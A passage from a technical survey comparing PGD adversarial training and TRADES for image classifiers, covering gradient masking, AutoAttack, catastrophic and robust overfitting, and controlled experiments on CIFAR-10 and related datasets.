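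If either loss is small enough on an example, the model is guaranteed to classify that example correctly under attack. The threshold is the smallest loss compatible with a mistake under attack. It is 0.69 for the robust-optimisation loss and, for any number of classes, about 0.41 for TRADES with β = 1 and 0.62 with β = 6. Minimising either loss therefore leads to a robust classifier if the classes are far enough apart and the model can bring the average loss close to zero. On CIFAR-10, where attacks still cause mistakes on about half the images in the experiments above, the average loss is too high for these guarantees to be very informative.

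When the loss can't approach zero, neither the robust-optimisation loss nor TRADES is consistent. For TRADES with β = 6, a classifier that is always wrong can have a loss of 0.6935, while the minimum is 0.6931. Raising β doesn't help, because moving the scores closer to zero makes the penalty arbitrarily small. Robey and colleagues also note that the TRADES objective isn't calibrated, which they attribute to how it approximates the divergence term.

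The KL penalty used in training almost vanishes when the clean and attacked scores are both close to zero, but the penalty in the original TRADES theorem does not. The theorem's penalty applies the surrogate loss to the product of the two scores divided by λ. With the base-2 logistic loss and λ = 0.1, the clean loss plus this penalty is 2.00 for the always-wrong classifier and 1.17 for one that always outputs a score of 1, so it separates the two classifiers in this example.

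## Tests of how close the attack comes to the true worst case

PGD may miss the worst perturbation in the ball, so a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. Researchers estimate the gap by running more attacks, including different kinds, on the same model.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in each image's perturbation ball and continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower. The endpoints were far apart, so the runs had reached more than one local maximum. Between two endpoints the loss dipped, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

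"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD also resists every other attack that uses only these gradients.

If none of 100,000 independent random restarts finds a much worse point, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. But an attacker needs only one such point, and in 3,072 dimensions a region can be wide and still have almost no volume. A box that covers 99% of the allowed range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image fills about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume. Gradient steps can carry a run into a small region from outside, but only if the loss rises towards it.

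The runs also share a loss function and a source of gradients, so they can all fail in the same way. If a network's computed gradient is zero throughout the ball, every run stays where it started and the losses may again cluster tightly.

Small differences between maxima can matter for images near a decision boundary. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one 40-step PGD run per image left 93.2% accuracy. Using twenty restarts reduced this to 90.4%, and lengthening each run to 100 steps reduced it further to 89.3%.

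### Training against a single step

A network trained on a weak attack can have no robustness to a stronger one, yet outscore a more robust network when both are tested only with the weak attack. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network once on FGSM examples and once on 7-step PGD examples. The FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against 7-step PGD. The PGD-trained network scored 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against 7-step PGD.

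Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and without a random start it produces only one perturbation per image for a given set of weights. The network can learn to recognise these patterns and infer the label from them, instead of ignoring small changes. When epsilon is small, the loss is often nearly linear across the ball, so FGSM finds almost the same points as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train with.

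The same collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, can happen suddenly partway through training. In *Bag of Tricks*, Li and colleagues describe robust accuracy falling to zero within a single training step. In one of their runs, the length of the input gradient grew about sixfold when the collapse occurred in the eleventh epoch.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM perturbations of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller change in the same direction caused more errors. In this failure, which they call epsilon overfitting, training had lowered the loss around the points that FGSM reached but left a region of errors between those points and the clean image.

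Several quite different changes to FGSM training prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.2% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, first layer with stride 2 | 83.1% | 44.4% |
| FGSM, smooth activation function | 74.9% | 43.0% |
| FGSM, fixed pixel mask for each image | 80.7% | 43.0% |
| 10-step PGD | 82.6% | 48.2% |

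GradAlign, a method from Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, penalises differences in direction between the gradient at the clean image and at a random nearby point. A stride of 2 makes the first layer move its window two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap less. It is surprising that a fixed mask works, because Wong and colleagues had credited random starts with preventing the collapse. Li and colleagues also gave each image one fixed noise pattern throughout training, and this worked about as well as drawing new noise each time.

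Remedies that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM, which uses larger random starts and does not clip the result to the ball, and AAER, which penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the clean originals. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, both methods had less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, had far higher accuracy.

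A defender can also watch for early signs of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine similarity between the two gradients that SORA uses to choose its step size. In one FGSM run, this similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven PGD steps often produces misleading gradients without special care. They saw no significant benefit from using more than ten steps.

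### Gradient masking and the 2018 audit

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist, so the model looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

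Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each cause of masking:

- **Non-differentiable steps.** A defence might round pixel values before classification, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The attack runs the real defence to get the output. When it computes gradients, it replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, such as leaving the image unchanged.
- **Randomness.** If the defence transforms each input at random, one gradient reflects only one draw. The attack averages the gradients over many draws.
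- **Very deep computation.** Some defences run a long optimisation loop on the input, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attack searches over a different variable, chosen so that it can bypass the loop.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences with masked gradients completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The other method, which adds stored adversarial examples from an earlier network to the training data, kept 15% at an epsilon about half as large.

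PGD adversarial training has survived the attacks tried against it, which is good evidence that it is robust but not proof. Athalye and colleagues note that a single successful attack breaks a defence, so a defender must show that none can succeed.

They also list five warning signs of masking. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks without gradients may beat white-box attacks. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient search misses. The attack may fail on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, or may not succeed more often when epsilon is larger. Each sign means the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples it could have found.

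Later researchers began to treat a model without these five signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise. The signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out because they do not cover every case.

### How AutoAttack works

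In the 2018 audit, experts had to design attacks for individual defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test intended for anyone to run without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its step size automatically, starting at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This lets it explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

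One version of Auto-PGD maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a margin-type loss, with a separate search for each of nine wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image, without using gradients, and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

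### Why the attack needs a margin loss

Cross-entropy can fail as an attack objective because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and two other classes have logits of 3 and 1. The true class then has a probability of 0.87, and the gradient is large enough to use. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision the same but reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to about e⁻²⁰⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

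Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD barely affected the model, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better. In the full evaluation, Auto-PGD left the model with 79.67% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 41.16% when it used the margin-type loss.

The simplest margin loss, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the quantity that BETA maximises, the highest wrong logit minus the true one. It doesn't flatten out as confidence grows, but it does still depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

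$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{f_y-\max_{j\ne y}f_j}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}}$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the logit of class *j*, and *f*₍₁₎ and *f*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The search for a particular wrong class uses a slightly different denominator.

Cross-entropy can also be highest at a perturbation that causes no mistake, as the ten-class example from Robey and colleagues showed. Because of these problems, changing the loss strengthened the attack much more than improving the step size did. Across 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD attack on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD left 54.00% on cross-entropy and 48.53% on the DLR loss.

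Overconfidence has caused the same problem in other applications. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data and attributes them to the limits of floating-point numbers. The standard DLR loss needs at least three classes, but a modified version for two classes solved the problem.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes a similar effect in text classifiers. On a set of film reviews, rescaling a model's logits to make it overconfident raised its accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 17.82% to 54.35% without changing its predictions on clean text. Training with DDi, Latorre and colleagues' alternative to the usual weight update, gave 56.54%. But the DDi model was also extremely overconfident, and most of its apparent gain disappeared once the attacker corrected for this.

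### The original models under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. One model's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

The original PGD and TRADES models lost much less accuracy. The table shows their accuracies at epsilons of 8/255 and 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

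| Model | Clean | First reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 98.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 99.5% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |

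(The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues gives 45.8% under 20-step PGD for a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, which is probably a different trained copy.)

On CIFAR-10, both models lost about three points, so PGD had modestly overestimated their robustness, and TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. Square Attack was much less effective than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative.

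The MNIST results fit less well with the idea that PGD is close to the best attack. An attack that uses no gradients beat both versions of Auto-PGD on both models, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The differences are at most two points, however, so any masking is mild. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues also concerned only attacks that use gradients, so this result does not contradict it.

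AutoAttack can also miss the worst case. One defence in the evaluation makes the model's output jump abruptly as the input changes, so gradients are of little use. Its reported accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more tries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds the true worst case.

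For ordinary adversarially trained models, stronger testing seems to change little. Gowal and colleagues tested two published CIFAR-10 models with their own combination of attacks, using more restarts, and got robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% from AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks with a combination built automatically from the same kinds of attack.

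### Unstable training in TRADES

The original TRADES models held up well, but the method can produce masked gradients with other settings. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained an 18-layer residual network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. They used β = 3, minibatches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. One typical run had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

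Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.15% on its own, while each of the three gradient attacks left it at about 19%. The gradient-free attack was again more effective, this time by a wide margin. Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

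| β | Minibatches of 128 | Minibatches of 256 | Minibatches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also reduced instability. With β = 3 and minibatches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Stability depended on the dataset too, as with β = 3 and minibatches of 256, none of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, but all three on Tiny ImageNet were. Reducing the learning rate during training, as is usual, stabilised the CIFAR-100 runs at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where PGD accuracy was 28.80% and AutoAttack accuracy only 4.82%.

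These failures are easy to miss because developers often use PGD accuracy on validation data to choose which version of a model to keep. A model with masked gradients scores higher on that test, so developers are more likely to keep it.

### Detecting and explaining the instability

Li and colleagues detect masking with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If *g* is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the attacked input and δ is the perturbation that PGD found, it is:

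$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-g\cdot\delta$$

FOSC is how much further the loss would rise if it were linear and the attack moved to the best corner of the ball. In the earlier example of PGD on a two-input linear classifier, the attack ends at that corner, so its FOSC is zero. A large value means that the attack stopped where the gradient still pointed to higher losses. Li and colleagues also measure how well the signs of the gradients at different attack steps agree. In an unstable run, both measures changed sharply within the same epoch, while accuracy under 10-step PGD barely moved.

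FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect the rounding problem that overconfident models cause. It suits the kind of masking seen here, where the loss surface is jagged and the gradient keeps changing direction.

Li and colleagues propose that the network overfits to the TRADES attacker. The network can keep the KL penalty small by making the loss surface so uneven that gradient searches no longer find large differences between the clean and attacked outputs. In the unstable run, the trouble began in epoch 102. The gradient of the KL penalty had spikes at that point, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady.

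At about the same time, the network's training accuracy on attacked images rose close to its accuracy on clean ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. Li and colleagues call this clearly abnormal. The sudden change is stronger evidence than the higher accuracy on attacked images, because the TRADES attacker can push a misclassified image towards its correct class.

They tested their explanation directly by keeping the TRADES loss but replacing its attacker with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. This almost eliminated the instability, which supports the explanation. The table compares average results on CIFAR-100, including those for a remedy that keeps the original attacker.

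| TRADES training | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable runs | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable runs | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Cross-entropy attacker | 50.26% | 24.22% | 19.98% |
| Noise remedy, same seeds as the unstable runs | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The idea for the remedy came from runs that recovered without help. In one of these, clean training accuracy dipped in epoch 142 and FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues think that a difficult minibatch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region. They check FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, try to produce such an update deliberately by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten minibatches of the next epoch. They also never keep a model whose FOSC is above the threshold.

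Adversarial weight perturbation is an existing method for flattening the loss surface that trains the network to keep its loss low under small harmful changes to the weights. It did not help. All twenty runs with it were unstable, ten at β = 1 and ten at β = 3.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust TRADES as a baseline for problems with many classes unless they apply the paper's remedy, but the results support a narrower warning. At β = 6, the recommended value for CIFAR-10, instability was rare on CIFAR-100 and absent from the six CIFAR-10 runs. The risk is greatest for someone who lowers β to gain clean accuracy and then checks robustness only with PGD. All these runs used the same 18-layer design, so the frequency of instability may differ for larger networks.

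### Masking under other losses

Gowal and colleagues found masking in MART, the relative of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified inputs. In their most extreme case, a 70-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

They did not see a comparable drop with TRADES. The table shows the accuracies of smaller networks, also trained with extra images, under 40-step PGD on a margin loss and under the stronger attacks. During training, the attack on each network maximised either the loss's usual objective or a margin.

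| Training loss and attacker | 40-step PGD | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-optimisation loss, cross-entropy attacker | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| Robust-optimisation loss, margin attacker | 61.53% | 55.18% |
| TRADES, KL attacker | 61.11% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, margin attacker | 61.37% | 57.82% |

Standard TRADES had the smallest drop, at 1.66 points. Training with the margin attacker produced the largest drops, even though margin losses are useful for testing. A network can adapt to the attack used in training, so the attack that best exposes errors in a finished model is not necessarily the best one to train against.

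These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues used wider networks and CIFAR-10, where instability was rare. Both groups found models that looked much more robust under a short PGD attack than under a varied set of attacks.

Gradient masking remains an open problem for testing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, lists the TRADES finding beside a more recent case, in which evaluators computed incorrect gradients through defences that use a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to clean each input before classification. The review describes the problem as "still evolving". According to the review, no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

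## Controlled comparisons of the two losses

The original TRADES network scored about nine points higher than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so the difference between them is real. However, the TRADES loss may not have caused it, because the networks also differed in how long they were trained. When later researchers trained networks with each loss under the same conditions, the gap usually shrank to one or two points.

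### The 2019 figures

Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network with TRADES and tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.031. They compared it with the network that Mądry and colleagues had published.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
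| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At β = 6, TRADES was 9.57 points more robust than PGD training and 2.38 points less accurate on clean images. Running the PGD attack for 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's robust accuracy only to 56.43%, and four other kinds of attack lowered it less than PGD did. On MNIST the two methods were nearly equal, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, for which they trained a PGD network themselves. On perturbations computed on an ordinary network, TRADES had 87.60% accuracy and PGD training had 84.39%, a lead of 3.21 points. But the TRADES network in this test was the β = 1 version, whose clean accuracy was already 3.15 points higher than the PGD network's, so almost all of the lead was present without any attack.

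### Robust overfitting

Much of the original gap came from when each network stopped training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked the robust error under 10-step PGD. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, the robust error on test images dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training while the error on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

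TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues ran the released TRADES code to completion with the same learning-rate schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

| Training | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

PGD training is 0.9 points better at the best checkpoint, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared an early-stopped TRADES network with a fully trained PGD network. Their paper lists 100 training epochs for TRADES, but Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the released code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. The best TRADES figure in the table is 7.3 points above the final PGD figure, which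 is most of the 9.57-point lead that Zhang and colleagues reported.

Rice and colleagues also repeated the 20-step test from the TRADES paper. Early-stopped PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES. With their own slightly stronger version of the attack, the errors were 43.2% and 45.0%, respectively. They concluded that early stopping alone can match virtually all the gains from newer algorithms. They describe both networks as having the same 28-layer design, but the TRADES paper reports 34 layers for its network.

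In these comparisons, Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its error on the test images. This makes the reported error a little too low, because a checkpoint can do better on those images partly by chance. To measure the effect, they trained an 18-layer network and chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead. The robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose on the test set. A bias of 0.2 points hardly matters for an effect of eight points, but it is not negligible when the two losses differ by less than one point.

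Robust overfitting also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. The table shows PGD training with l-infinity attacks on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping early. On the 18-layer network, masking a random patch of each training image gave a final robust error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. A stronger penalty on large weights did no better than 55.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks had lower errors throughout, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints remained. Only extra unlabelled images clearly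 improved on early stopping, with a robust error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint. But the error varied so much between epochs that it averaged 47.1% at the end.

### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found little agreement. Minibatches ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted 30 to 300 epochs. The papers also used three values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

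When the same 34-layer network was trained with PGD at different weight decays, raising the weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under 10-step PGD from 49.45% to 56.60%, and under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so measuring only clean accuracy would have missed the difference. With a lower weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner.

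Other settings also changed accuracy by several points. Increasing the minibatch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, though raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the drop. On an 18-layer network, replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%.

Pang and colleagues then trained TRADES with the same settings. The table pairs their runs at an epsilon of 8/255, using 34-layer ReLU networks of two widths. The last setting is the batch normalisation mode used while the attack runs during training. Training mode uses the mean and variance of the current minibatch, and evaluation mode uses running averages.

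| Width, weight decay, normalisation mode | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 × 10⁻⁴, training | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 10, 5 × 10⁻⁴, training | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| 10, 5 × 10⁻⁴, evaluation | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% |
| 20, 2 × 10⁻⁴, training | 86.73% | 49.03% | 84.50% | 51.18% |
| 20, 5 × 10⁻⁴, training | 86.97% | 53.26% | 85.87% | 54.22% |
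| 20, 5 × 10⁻⁴, evaluation | 87.62% | 53.14% | 86.43% | 54.39% |

In all six pairs, TRADES is 1.0 to 2.2 points more robust than PGD training and 1.1 to 2.2 points less accurate on clean images. The higher weight decay helps PGD training more than TRADES, which narrows the robustness gap. Pang and colleagues tuned their preferred settings on PGD training, which if anything puts TRADES at a disadvantage.

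Mismatched settings can change which loss does better and by how much. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and evaluation mode, which gave 51.54% under AutoAttack in these runs. Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and training mode for PGD, which gave 52.19%, or 0.65 points more. On the same narrower network, TRADES with its best settings beats PGD training with the weaker weight decay by 5.1 points.

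Network size is another confounder. The PGD network that Rice and colleagues released has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the original TRADES network's 53.1%. But the PGD network is twice as wide, and in Pang and colleagues' matched evaluation-mode runs, doubling the width raised the accuracy of PGD training by 1.2 points.

Pang and colleagues report one figure per setting and don't show how results vary across random seeds, so no single comparison is conclusive. They also chose checkpoints by accuracy under 10-step PGD, which can be misleading. In one of their tests on the 18-layer network, weakening the training attack raised clean accuracy by four points and barely changed accuracy under 10-step PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.5 points.

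### Separating the loss from the attacker

Gowal and colleagues ran a more careful comparison with 28-layer wide networks. They chose checkpoints on a separate validation set and tested them with a strong combination of attacks. PGD training reached 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 82.74% and 51.91%. With 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, PGD training reached 90.93% and 58.41%, and TRADES reached 88.36% and 59.45%. TRADES therefore led in robust accuracy by 1.1 points without the extra images and by 1.0 with them. Gowal and colleagues present this as evidence against Rice and colleagues' conclusion that early-stopped PGD training does as well as TRADES.

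MART, which is related to TRADES but emphasises misclassified images, was less consistent. It matched TRADES at 51.93% when trained without extra images, but reached 58.25% with them, slightly below PGD training.

The PGD training figures are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy without extra images. For TRADES, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on the validation set. Keeping the better of two runs adds about half a standard deviation on average, or 0.13 points if TRADES varies as much as PGD training, so it cannot explain TRADES's lead of 1.1 points. The loss of clean accuracy is less certain without extra images, where TRADES was 2.1 points lower but the clean accuracy of PGD training varied by 1.20 points between runs. With extra images, the loss is clear, at 2.6 points against a variation of 0.25.

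Gowal and colleagues also trained models using each loss with each of three attackers. The table shows the results without extra images. Standard PGD training combines the robust-optimisation loss with the cross-entropy attacker, and standard TRADES combines its own loss with the KL attacker.

| Attacker in training | Robust-optimisation loss, clean | Robust-optimisation loss, robust | TRADES loss, clean | TRADES loss, robust |
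|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 83.01% | 52.76% |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| Margin | 85.12% | 48.79% | 81.60% | 51.28% |

Without extra images, switching from the robust-optimisation loss to the TRADES loss adds 1.96 points of robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attacker. Switching to TRADES's own KL attacker then lowers it by 0.85 points, which leaves the 1.1-point gain in the standard comparison. That comparison therefore understates how much the TRADES loss improves robustness without extra images. With extra images, the TRADES loss adds only 0.57 points under the cross-entropy attacker, and the KL attacker adds another 0.47.

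The KL attacker works poorly with the robust-optimisation loss. It raises clean accuracy by more than three points but lowers robust accuracy by more than two. A likely reason is that the attacker sometimes moves a misclassified image towards the right class, which gives the network an easier example to train on.

PGD training can close most of the robustness gap with TRADES by using a larger epsilon in training. Gowal and colleagues trained with an epsilon of 9.6/255 and tested at the usual 8/255. Without extra images, PGD training reached 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy, which was only 0.1 points less robust than TRADES and nearly a point more accurate on clean images. With extra images, TRADES stayed 0.7 points ahead in robustness. TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger epsilon, possibly because β already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Part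 of the measured advantage of TRADES therefore comes from a different balance between the two, which PGD training can also achieve.

Simple changes to training had a larger effect than the choice of loss in these experiments. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 1.41 points without extra images. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing exactly when to stop mattered less. A 34-layer network of twice the width reached 52.91% with PGD training, more than the smaller network reached with TRADES.

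### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found a large difference between the losses when they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that a network could only memorise individual images. They trained 28-layer wide networks with a 10-step attack and used β = 6 for TRADES. With the true labels, networks trained with either loss reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. With random labels, networks trained with TRADES still reached almost 100% on both, but PGD training failed to converge.

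The network therefore has enough capacity to memorise random labels robustly, and the failure must lie in how PGD training gets there. Changing the architecture, the number of attack steps, the optimiser or epsilon did not help. Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients, and prove a bound on how much the gradient can change between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

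*J* is the worst-case loss on an example, and *L* is the clean loss. The gradients are with respect to the weights, and *K* bounds how fast the gradient of *L* changes as the input moves. When the two sets of weights are close, the first term on the right is small, but 2ε*K* is not. A tiny weight update can make the worst perturbation jump to another part of the ball, where the gradient may be quite different.

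The bound allows such jumps but doesn't show that they occur, so Dong and colleagues also measured them. They moved the weights of an untrained network along a random direction and recomputed the attacks. The gradient of the robust-optimisation loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and the clean loss changed much more smoothly. During PGD training, the gradients for the same images also agreed less from one epoch to the next.

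The worst perturbation in TRADES can also change abruptly, but this matters little early in training, when the KL penalty has a much smaller gradient than the clean cross-entropy. In the first 25 epochs on random labels, the model trained with TRADES improved only on clean images, and it learned the attacked versions afterwards.

If this order is what helps, PGD training should also succeed when it starts with clean images. Dong and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the clean and attacked cross-entropies, gradually shifting the weight from the clean loss to the attacked one, and training converged on random labels. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation because the experiment changes only the loss, in the direction the explanation requires.

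The result is weak evidence of which loss makes a better classifier, since memorising random labels is useless in itself. The ability to memorise them may even be a weakness, because Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorisation. Some attacked images are so close to another class that a fully confident label is wrong for them, and a network that fits those labels learns noise. Rice and colleagues showed that both losses are prone to robust overfitting on real data. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units) barely affected how well TRADES memorised random labels.

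### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each loss. The network is narrower than the one Gowal and colleagues used. Every run used the same training schedule, and the table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.00 ± 0.47% | 53.41 ± 0.28% | 49.12 ± 0.21% |
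| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94 ± 1.84% | 50.23 ± 0.39% | 47.51 ± 0.33% |
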